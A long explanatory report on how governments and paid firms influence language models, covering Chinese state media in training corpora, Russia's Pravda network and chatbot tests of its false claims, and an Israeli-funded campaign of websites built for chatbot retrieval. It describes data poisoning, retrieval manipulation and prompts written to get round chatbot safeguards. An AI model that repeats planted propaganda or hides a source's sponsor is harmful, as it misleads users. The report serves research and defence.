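They tested this first with human judges and published their plan in advance. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Translation put both answers in the same language, so the assistants did not know which one had come from a Chinese question. On questions about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. (That average conceals some variation, because individual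 questions about other countries often leaned clearly one way or the other.)

The researchers also ran the test on four commercial models, with AI models judging the answers. The Chinese-prompted answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese.

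The researchers had written these questions themselves, and some were blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. So they repeated the comparison with questions from real users. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT models, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models' answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

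The researchers estimate that only 1.7 per cent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users asked for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a document for work, and in about 30 per cent they asked for information or an opinion.

Every current model in the website's tests still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Chinese leaders and institutions, and the newer ones tend to be more positive than their predecessors.

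The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developer has to follow China's rules for AI, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of the questions, in both languages. The two companies may have used different training text, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, a government seems to have far more influence on a model's answers when it regulates the developer than when the developer only trains on its newspapers.

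### Thirty-seven other countries

If media control explains the Chinese results, other governments that control their press should benefit too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language, so that each country's own press was likely to supply much of the text about its politics. They asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, in the official language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

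In countries with little press freedom, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, they were about as favourable as the English answers or slightly less so. The project website's tests of current models, which now cover 38 countries, found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the national-language answers were.

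When the researchers asked about the United States in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so it does not come from a general tendency to be more positive in certain languages. The original pattern held when they replaced the press freedom index with other measures of censorship and media control. But the result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much text their people put online.

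Questions about individual leaders produced much smaller differences, and the Claude models showed almost none. Waight and colleagues think this is because Claude generally avoids judging politicians. If they are right, a developer's policy can keep much of the slant out of the answers, at least on the questions it covers.

### Why this text has so much effect

State-coordinated text makes up less than 2 per cent of the Chinese documents, but a model's answer to a question about a Party congress depends mostly on the training documents about Party congresses, where the share is far higher. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of consistently phrased text on a subject, in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

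Scripts make the newspapers' phrasing unusually consistent. In a sample of 41,517 scripted articles, 6,499 carried text that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. Repetition helps a model memorise a phrase. CulturaX's makers removed duplicate pages, but a script can survive if the pages it appears on are otherwise different. Free access also helps state media enter training data, while publishers such as the *New York Times* are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment.

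It is easier for one government to dominate the text in a language when most of its speakers live in that government's country. About 71 per cent of Chinese speakers live in China, whereas journalists in dozens of countries write in English. Smaller languages can be more exposed to state media than Chinese is. Li and colleagues found that state media, mostly under government control, supply 8.3 per cent of the pages in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of those in Belarusian.

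The mechanism can work without censorship or bad faith. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues looked at what models had learned about national vaccination schedules. The results suggest that public health bodies also influence models, and that it again matters whether a language is spoken mainly in one country.

### What censorship leaves out

Removing every matched document would not bring back the articles that Chinese censors kept off the web. Yang and Roberts (2021) examined this problem before chatbots became popular. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, they compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship.

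The mainland block on Chinese Wikipedia cut its traffic by about 3 million page views a day. Research on an earlier block in 2005 had found that people outside the mainland also wrote less once they had lost much of their audience. Baidu's online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, grew to 16 million entries by 2019, sixteen times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and engineers increasingly chose it as training data because of its size. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register their real names. On sensitive subjects, it accepts only government media as sources. Baidu Baike had no entry for the "June 4th Incident", the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and Yang and Roberts received an error message when they tried to create one.

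Yang and Roberts then compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The same algorithm had produced one set of embeddings from each encyclopedia. They measured, for example, whether words about democracy lay closer to words such as "stability" or to words such as "chaos". The two encyclopedias gave significantly different results for democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history.

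The difference also affected programs that Yang and Roberts trained to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. The programs used the same labelled headlines for training and differed only in their embeddings, but they disagreed significantly about headlines that mentioned elections, freedom or the Communist Party. An engineer with no political intention could have produced this result by choosing the bigger encyclopedia.

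The experiment cannot isolate the effect of missing entries, because Baidu Baike also has slanted ones and the two encyclopedias have different writers. It probably understates that effect, because embeddings can be compared only for words that occur in both encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts had to drop six of the words they wanted to study for this reason, and any subject that censors had removed completely would also have gone unmeasured.

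The search of CulturaX has the same limitation, because it counted copied text. The comparison of 37 countries partly makes up for this, since press freedom indexes reflect what journalists cannot publish as well as what governments publish themselves. But the comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from censorship.

### Other explanations

Models may describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese partly because people in China write more favourably about it than foreigners do. This could happen even without scripts from the Publicity Department. The Llama experiment gives this explanation some support, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other news on similar subjects. And if patriotism were the main cause, models should also describe Norway more favourably in Norwegian, but they do not.

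Another test is to compare answers in simplified characters, which people on the mainland use, with answers in traditional characters, which people in Taiwan mostly use. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found that both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced less propaganda in traditional characters than in simplified ones, and that it appeared in under 2.5 per cent of the answers in traditional characters. This suggests that mainland text matters more than the Chinese language itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a similar difference for questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, but it tested only traditional characters.

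Neither comparison can fully separate the mainland state from its public. Decades of controlled news have influenced what people in China believe and what they dare to write, so some of the "ordinary" opinion in a corpus is an effect of state media. This makes the influence very hard to filter out, because at some point the filter would be removing what Chinese people think.

English is also a questionable baseline. If American and British journalists are unfairly hostile to China, a model's English answers could be the slanted ones. In the study of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese, and the results held, except for one model when Chinese was the baseline. The Llama experiment avoids the problem because it compares answers in the same language. But the commercial models' answers about China were compared only with their answers in English,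 which shows that answers in the two languages differ but not which are fairer.

The use of AI judges is a smaller concern, because the nine human judges found the same pattern, and correcting the AI judges' errors with human ratings barely changed the estimates in the language comparison. The Llama experiment, however, relied on GPT-4o's judgement.

The greatest uncertainty is how far that experiment resembles commercial training. The researchers trained the Llama model on the Chinese text last, and later training data tends to influence models more. The model's earlier training data also contained little other Chinese that might have balanced the new material. Both differences probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers obtained similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but the effect weakened when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, which suggests that a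 developer's later training can offset some of it. Waight and colleagues claim only to have shown a plausible mechanism. The direction of the effect seems well established, but nobody outside the companies knows its size in a commercial model.

### The five questions about power

The Chinese state can change what a training corpus contains by adding text and by keeping text out. This probably alters commercial models, though no one has trained one with and without the text to measure the difference.

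Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintended. Newspapers printed nearly all the scripted articles before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which supports this view. The mechanism resembles data poisoning, in which someone plants text to change a model, but without that intent. The researchers worry that governments will now start influencing models deliberately.

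Developers can block some of the influence. Filtering out a list of official websites would remove little of it, while searching for wording copied from state media would catch more. A policy of not judging politicians appears to keep some of the slant out of a model's answers. None of these measures would add the missing articles to the training data.

Hardly anyone is accountable for how Chinese state media affects Western models. The Publicity Department answers to the Party, and neither it nor a manufacturer that repeats an official phrase on its website has to explain itself to people who use an American chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic could at least disclose how much of this text they trained on, but researchers still have to infer it from the phrases the companies' models reproduce.

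## Russia's Pravda network and the evidence that it changes chatbots

Chinese state media seem to have influenced language models by accident, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news websites, is suspected of publishing text so that models will pick it up. It is the best-known suspected case, largely because of a March 2025 test in which chatbots repeated its false claims in a third of their answers. Other researchers have since found much lower rates, and very little of the evidence on either side concerns what models learn in training.

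### A publisher with hardly any readers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran that test and described the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). According to the report, the network began in April 2022, two months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. The network is separate from Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site.

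By early 2025, the Pravda network had about 150 sites in dozens of languages. Around 70 targeted European countries, around 40 addressed Ukrainian cities and regions in Russian, and the rest covered other parts of the world or themes such as NATO and Donald Trump. The sites do no reporting of their own and instead republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, relying heavily on machine translation. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes how this keeps material from sanctioned Russian outlets in circulation.

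The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, produced the usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024. It found that a sample of the sites published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, and scaled that up to a year. The sample left out some of the busiest sites, so the true number is probably higher.

Few people read the Pravda network's sites. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 monthly visitors for one of the English-language sites and 1,006 for the NATO site, against 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Even if all 150 sites drew 1,000 visitors each, the network would have about one per cent of RT's audience. Its channels on the messaging app Telegram average 43 followers.

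### Whether the operators are writing for machines

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch that the network was probably designed to influence AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The term covers both text that a model is trained on and text that a chatbot finds through a web search.

Some further evidence supports the inference. Viginum found that the operators work to raise their pages in search results. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites spread Dougan's stories, but that doesn't mean he was speaking for the people who run them. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* quotes leaked documents that describe a similar goal, to shape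 what AI systems will later "know" about the origins of the war.

Still, the founders are very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind, because the network is seven months older than ChatGPT and DFRLab traces its earliest version back to 2014. Sanctions give the operators another reason to copy RT's articles to new addresses, and a contractor whose client rewards volume would also publish millions of unread articles. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) add in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

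Researchers' claims about the network's purpose have strengthened faster than the evidence. The American Sunlight Project wrote in February 2025 that the network was "likely" designed to manipulate models. A month later NewsGuard announced that it had "confirmed" this, although a test of chatbots' answers can't establish a publisher's motives. The operators probably want models to pick up their text now, since so many people have told them it works, but the evidence of that intent is mostly circumstantial.

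### Four tests with conflicting results

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025, partly to check NewsGuard's, and published it in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In July 2026, Euronews reported on a test by the British think tank Demos (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). Demos examined a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded it in 2021. A month after the Euronews report, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard published a test of claims from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Some of the counts below come from Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*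 (2026) and from *AI Manipulation*, a page by the Demos researcher Miller.

| Test | Questions | Systems | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, each put in an innocent, a leading and a malign way | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | 33.55% failed, 48.22% debunked the claim, 18.22% gave no real answer |
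| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on well-known claims, 5 on obscure ones | 4 chatbots, 8 runs each, 416 answers | Confirming the claim | 5% failed; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in English, French and German | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% failed, 30.9% did not mention what the source was, 52% rejected the claim |
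| NPR, August 2026 | 15 false claims, each put neutrally and in a leading way | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | Not challenging the claim at all | 6.7% failed; about 75% debunked the claim |

NPR put the same 30 questions to four search engines, which did worse than the chatbots. On 18 of the 120 first pages of results (15 per cent), the only relevant links repeated the false claim. One of the engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, although most still rejected the claims. Google's summaries were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

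### Why the figures differ

A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a malign user trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around its safeguards. Other prompts also produced failures. Six of the ten chatbots repeated a false claim when NewsGuard asked why Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. But the malign prompts alone could have produced a failure rate of 33 per cent if the chatbots had obeyed them all, and NewsGuard's report gives no separate results for the three styles of prompt. Its headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues, who used only neutral questions, complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

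How answers are scored matters about as much. In NPR's test, 12 of 180 answers failed completely, but about a quarter fell short of a debunking once mixed answers, which NPR classed separately, are included. For example, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Under NewsGuard's 2025 rule, that answer is misinformation with a caveat. Scored that way, the failure rate in NPR's test would be between 7 and 25 per cent.

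Some researchers count how often chatbots cite Russian sources, but a chatbot can cite a site in order to contradict it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots cited sources that belong to the Russian state, a much wider group than the Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link in 34 answers, only four of which used it to support a false claim. But of the other 30, a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports" and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

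The tests also covered different products. Demos used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says it offered only to software developers and has since retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its consumer product. NPR and Alyukov and colleagues asked questions only in English, but Euronews (2026) reported research by the Policy Genome project in which the share of answers containing propaganda depended on the language of the question.

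The table does not show steady improvement. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions about the news. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, so making it more helpful can also make it less accurate.

### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to "data voids", a term from search engine research for subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that looks up whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine finds plenty of established news outlets. If it looks up whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, it may find almost nothing but the Pravda sites and use those.

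The citations follow this pattern. None of the 96 answers to the three general questions cited a Pravda site. The 160 answers to NewsGuard's five questions contained 14 Pravda citations, and the 160 answers to the five obscure questions, which the researchers had modelled on particular Pravda stories, contained 20.

The false answers fit the explanation less well. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited one, but it rarely supported the false claim. Gemini may have relied on other pages or on its training, or it may have made something up, which Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The network only copies claims, so they are usually also available on RT or from the influencers who started them, and a chatbot that repeats one may never have encountered a Pravda page.

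Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, reported by Abu-Fadel, provides better evidence that coverage matters. Models rejected 93 per cent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 per cent of those that none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already attracting attention, so their articles may not account for the whole difference. The articles could still help explain why NewsGuard's questions gave such different results in April. By then NewsGuard's own report, which lists several of the claims as false, had been online for almost seven weeks.

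Gaps and manipulation can occur together, although Alyukov and colleagues present gaps as an alternative to manipulation. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites earlier research in which pro-Kremlin operations exploited such gaps to push their own sources up the rankings. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's 2025 report, also treats the gaps as something propagandists exploit. A false story often creates its own gap. When a propagandist invents a Russian strike that killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy, the false story is the only account until somebody debunks it, because no reporter has covered a strike that didn't happen.

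Alyukov and colleagues reply that if the operators were aiming at gaps, they would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of translating everything. That is a fair point about intention, but a network that republishes everything will fill some gaps even if its operators aren't trying to. The gap explanation is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a developer that blocks the Pravda sites could still have nothing accurate to offer about laboratories in Armenia, whereas one good article might be enough to correct the answer.

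### Retrieval, mistaken for training

None of these tests shows that the network changed a model. Every chatbot in NPR's test had access to the web, and Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots that could search it. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot repeated a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report on 6 March. No developer could have trained a model on that article and released it in two weeks, so the chatbot must have looked it up.

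In its opening sentence, NewsGuard carefully refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", but its report later describes operations like this one as saturating training data. Some of the press repeated that claim. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered the training data. NewsGuard also wrote that 3.6 million articles are "now incorporated" in the outputs of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its test cited 92 articles.

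After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Microsoft didn't have to retrain a model for this change. Miller points out that attackers don't have to change the model either, since they can plant pages for a search tool to find, which works immediately.

The tests also do not measure model values. Their questions are about events, such as whether Zelensky bought Hitler's Eagle's Nest retreat with Western aid, and a chatbot can get these wrong without any tendency to favour Russia. Nobody has run a training experiment on Pravda network content like the one Waight and colleagues ran on Chinese state media.

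### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab has looked for evidence about training in two places, starting with Wikipedia, which many developers train on. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab reports 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, which it counted with the Finnish company CheckFirst. A footnote link doesn't add the linked article to a training corpus, but an editor may have restated the article's claim in Wikipedia's neutral prose, where a filter for Pravda addresses would miss it. Not all the text citing the network favours Russia. The Ukrainian edition, which had 580 of the links, concentrated on the war and recorded Russian military losses in detail.

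The second was Common Crawl itself. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that the archive held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to copy because it provides a sitemap, a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow, but ordinary publishers who want to appear in search results also provide sitemaps.

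DFRLab tested whether such text reaches a model by having Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, complete the openings of known articles, much as Waight and colleagues did with commercial models. A base model is better for this test than a chatbot, because post-training can hide what a chatbot has memorised. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year.

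That result concerns RT. DFRLab couldn't run a useful test on the Pravda network, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The 40,000 Pravda pages are in an archive that developers use, but nobody has shown that a model learned from them. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true of RT's article but unproven for Pravda's.

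DFRLab found little or no trace of other campaigns in the model. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce any that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Web design kept many articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, out of Common Crawl. Many of the group's sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run it, so it saved empty pages. The same firms also host paid press releases as plain text, and the model reproduced one from a Chinese state broadcaster nearly word for word. The choice of template determined which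 text could reach a model, though the people who built the sites probably gave no thought to crawlers.

### One page in fifty thousand

A single release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items. Set against one release, the English Pravda pages come to

$$\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.002\%$$

or one page in 50,000. The true share of any single release is smaller, because the 40,000 accumulated over many releases. On the other hand, the figure covers only one of about 150 sites.

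Pravda's influence on a particular answer depends more on its share of the text about that subject than on its share of the whole archive, as with Chinese state media and questions about the Communist Party. In a hypothetical archive with a million pages about NATO's role in Ukraine, 5,000 of them from Pravda, the network would supply 0.5 per cent of the pages on that subject. If the same archive had 60 pages about the laboratories in Armenia and 50 came from Pravda, the network would supply 83 per cent. DFRLab makes this argument about the laboratories in Ukraine, a subject on which Russian outlets have published a great deal and others little. It expects the imbalance to be worse in languages with less text.

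The argument has limits. Few people ask about laboratories in Armenia. The 50 pages may be copies of a single story, in which case a developer who removes duplicates would keep only one or two. Adding ten fact-checks would cut the network's share from 83 to 71 per cent, or to far less if the duplicates had been removed. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment planted a hidden flaw, which is a different task from changing a model's answers about NATO when a million other pages discuss it.

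### Intention without a proven effect

Chinese state media probably changed commercial models without anyone intending it. The Pravda network's operators probably do intend to change models, but the evidence shows only that chatbots sometimes look up their pages. Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, and no one has yet shown that the operators have that kind of power over what a model learns. The one piece of Russian text that DFRLab could recover from a model came from RT, which publishes openly and has millions of readers. The timing of the test may explain this result, but the result is still a reason not to assume that covert sites influence models more than official ones do.

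Developers should also find the network easier to keep out than the Chinese text, because the Pravda articles are on sites that several organisations monitor, while most copies of Chinese state media are on unrelated websites. *TildeOpen LLM* discusses the network in explaining how its developers filter propaganda. But NewsGuard warns that the operators keep adding domains, and that blocking them all would leave the same claims at their sources.

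A government can act on evidence of intent before anyone has measured an effect. Viginum concluded that the network meets the French criteria for foreign digital interference because of who runs it and how it behaves. It did not have to show that a model had learned anything from the network. A regulator that can act only against developers has to wait for a chatbot to give a bad answer, then establish whether the answer came from the model or from a page the chatbot had just looked up.

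## Paid text written for chatbots: an Israeli government contract and commercial marketing

Clock Tower X, an American company that works for the Israeli government, set out its plans for chatbots in a contract on public file with the US Department of Justice, whereas researchers have had to guess what the Pravda network's operators want from chatbots. In 2025 the company agreed to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The online magazine Responsible Statecraft took this to mean that the company would create websites on Israel's behalf to influence how models such as ChatGPT frame topics.

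Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, runs Clock Tower X. The contract shows who is paying and what they want, but it is much less clear whether any model has changed as a result.

### What the money bought

Israel hired Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, through Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group. Havas works for the Israeli government's advertising agency and took on the firm as a subcontractor. Shaw (2025) reports in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* that, under the original terms, Havas would pay $1.5 million a month for four months, $6 million in all, and Clock Tower X would add matching funds. Each month, the firm had to make at least 100 original videos, graphics and other items, mostly for young people on platforms such as TikTok, and buy 50 million advertising views. The websites for chatbots were one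 part of this campaign, whose official purpose was to combat antisemitism.

The contract then grew. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, reports a December 2025 filing that raised its value from $6 million to $9 million. A June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven further monthly payments of $4.5 million, for April to October. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza*, which comes from an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site, puts the total at $46.5 million. That figure matches the following sum, in millions of dollars:

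$$6 + 9 + (7 \times 4.5) = 46.5$$

The sum counts the $9 million as new money. If the $9 million already included the first $6 million, as Poulson's account implies, the total would be $40.5 million. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* describes the $9 million as a newer arrangement that followed the monthly payments, which better fits the higher total.

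Neither total is a budget for influencing chatbots. The June filing labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising", and The Intercept (2026) traced $6 million to a company involved in a text-message campaign. No published figure separates the cost of the websites from the rest. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israeli government allocated about $730 million for public diplomacy in 2026, more than four times the 2025 amount.

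### Which chatbots cited the websites

The Washington Examiner counted at least 11 websites, each with its own theme. Econora covers trade between the United States and Israel, Allyvia covers their military alliance, and Paxpoint covers Israel's pursuit of peace. Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checking site. Most of the sites attract only a few hundred visitors a month, and all disclose that Clock Tower X distributes their material on behalf of the State of Israel.

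Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it would use the sites' content. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems now use information from the sites, but declined to share data.

Journalists at Drop Site asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether more military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States. Perplexity answered only "yes" and listed Allyvia as its main source. *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the investigation in Correio do Brasil, adds that Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. Drop Site then asked five chatbots for the latest news on Paxpoint, to see whether they would mention who was behind it.

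| Chatbot | Did it cite the websites? | Did it disclose Paxpoint's link to Israel? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes, in Drop Site's test | No |
| Copilot | Yes, in Drop Site's test | No |
| ChatGPT | Not in tests by Axios and the Washington Examiner | Yes |
| Claude | Not in the Washington Examiner's test | Yes |
| Gemini | Not in the Washington Examiner's test | Yes |

The results could mean that Perplexity and Copilot choose or describe sources less carefully than the others. But the journalists asked different questions at different times, and none has published a large set of prompts. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on outside search services, so its sources can vary from moment to moment.

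The tests show only that two chatbots sometimes cite the websites, although disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis concluded that the campaign is working. Perplexity might have answered "yes" without Allyvia. Testing for power as Dahl defines it would require repeating the question with Allyvia blocked, which nobody has done.

The contract sets a different standard, "sentiment movement" among the people the campaign reaches. The signs are poor by that standard, since a Pew survey found that 60 per cent of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. But the survey can't show whether the campaign worked either, because opinion might have fallen further without it.

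### Retrieval again, and the word "poisoning"

All these tests concern retrieval. For evidence about training, Drop Site searched Common Crawl and found that the archive had begun to save the Clock Tower X sites in early 2026. Drop Site presents this as successful infiltration of training data but, as with the Pravda sites, presence in the archive does not prove that any model was trained on them. Common Crawl notes that other organisations typically filter its data before models are trained on it. No one has published a test of whether a model can complete the sites' articles from memory, like DFRLab's test with an RT article, and no one has compared models trained with and without the articles.

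Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that the idea that anyone can influence AI systems directly is a misconception. He said he aims to present information so that chatbots are "more likely to retrieve it when someone asks a question". People who sell influence usually have reason to exaggerate it, which makes his modest description more believable. But he may also have reason to understate his influence, because helping chatbots find sources sounds better than changing what models believe.

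The term "LLM poisoning", which critics often use for the campaign, doesn't fit a website written for a chatbot's search tool. Data poisoning means planting text in a training corpus, and writing for a search tool isn't that, even if a crawler later copies the site into a corpus. The definition is also hard to apply to what people publish on their own websites. A museum that rewrites its web pages partly so that future models will describe it accurately is trying to change what those models learn, but few people would call that poisoning.

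One way to draw the line is by deception. Objectionable poisoning would then cover hiding who wrote a text, putting it on other people's pages, or trying to plant behaviour that the developer would never knowingly accept. Clock Tower X's websites are hard to classify on this test because their names and designs suggest independent organisations, but they do carry the disclosure at the bottom of the page.

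### A law that places the duty on the influencer

So much is known about this case because of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), which covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or another foreign client. They must register with the Department of Justice within ten days of agreeing to the work and before starting it. They must file their contracts, or a description of any oral agreement, and update the filings when the terms change. They must also file copies of the material they distribute and label it with the client's name. Anyone can read the filings online, and violations can bring penalties.

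FARA is a disclosure law. It does not require the text to be true or balanced, and it gives the US government no power to take the websites down.

The Act defines political activity as anything an agent believes will influence, or intends to influence, American officials or "any section of the public" on questions of policy. Text written for a chatbot falls within that definition if the agent wants to reach the chatbot's users. The duty to disclose therefore applies even if no chatbot cites the text and no model learns from it. Clock Tower X had to disclose its plan to influence chatbots at the outset.

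According to a U.S. Department of Justice index, Clock Tower X later made 38 filings of informational material for the campaign between 29 May and 2 August 2026. Parscale cites this record in his defence. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, since the company had already declared the websites and its work on them. He also argues that it is ethical to make sure accurate information about Israel appears in AI systems because they now affect public understanding so much. On this view, the company does the same work as any government's press office, but more openly than most.

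Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns on government ethics, replied that this is not normal lobbying and that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. Parscale's answer is legally strong but weaker as an account of what chatbot users know. People learn from the filings only if they look for them, and someone who asks Perplexity about military cooperation has no reason to search a Justice Department database for a company called Clock Tower X.

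The label on each website is supposed to solve that problem, but Perplexity and Copilot left it out when they described Paxpoint. Perplexity told Drop Site that it provides links so that people can check the original sources and reach their own conclusions. The label is at the bottom of the linked page.

When a model has learned from an article in training, its answer may include no link to the source. The disclosure could also be lost before training begins. It comes after the menu and the copyright line in an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, explain that the tools that turn web pages into training text discard menus and other standard text around the main content. A tool that removes the copyright line could easily remove the disclosure with it. Nobody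 has checked what happened to the Clock Tower X pages. Even if the disclosure stays in the corpus, the model may learn an article's claims without learning to connect them with the Israeli government.

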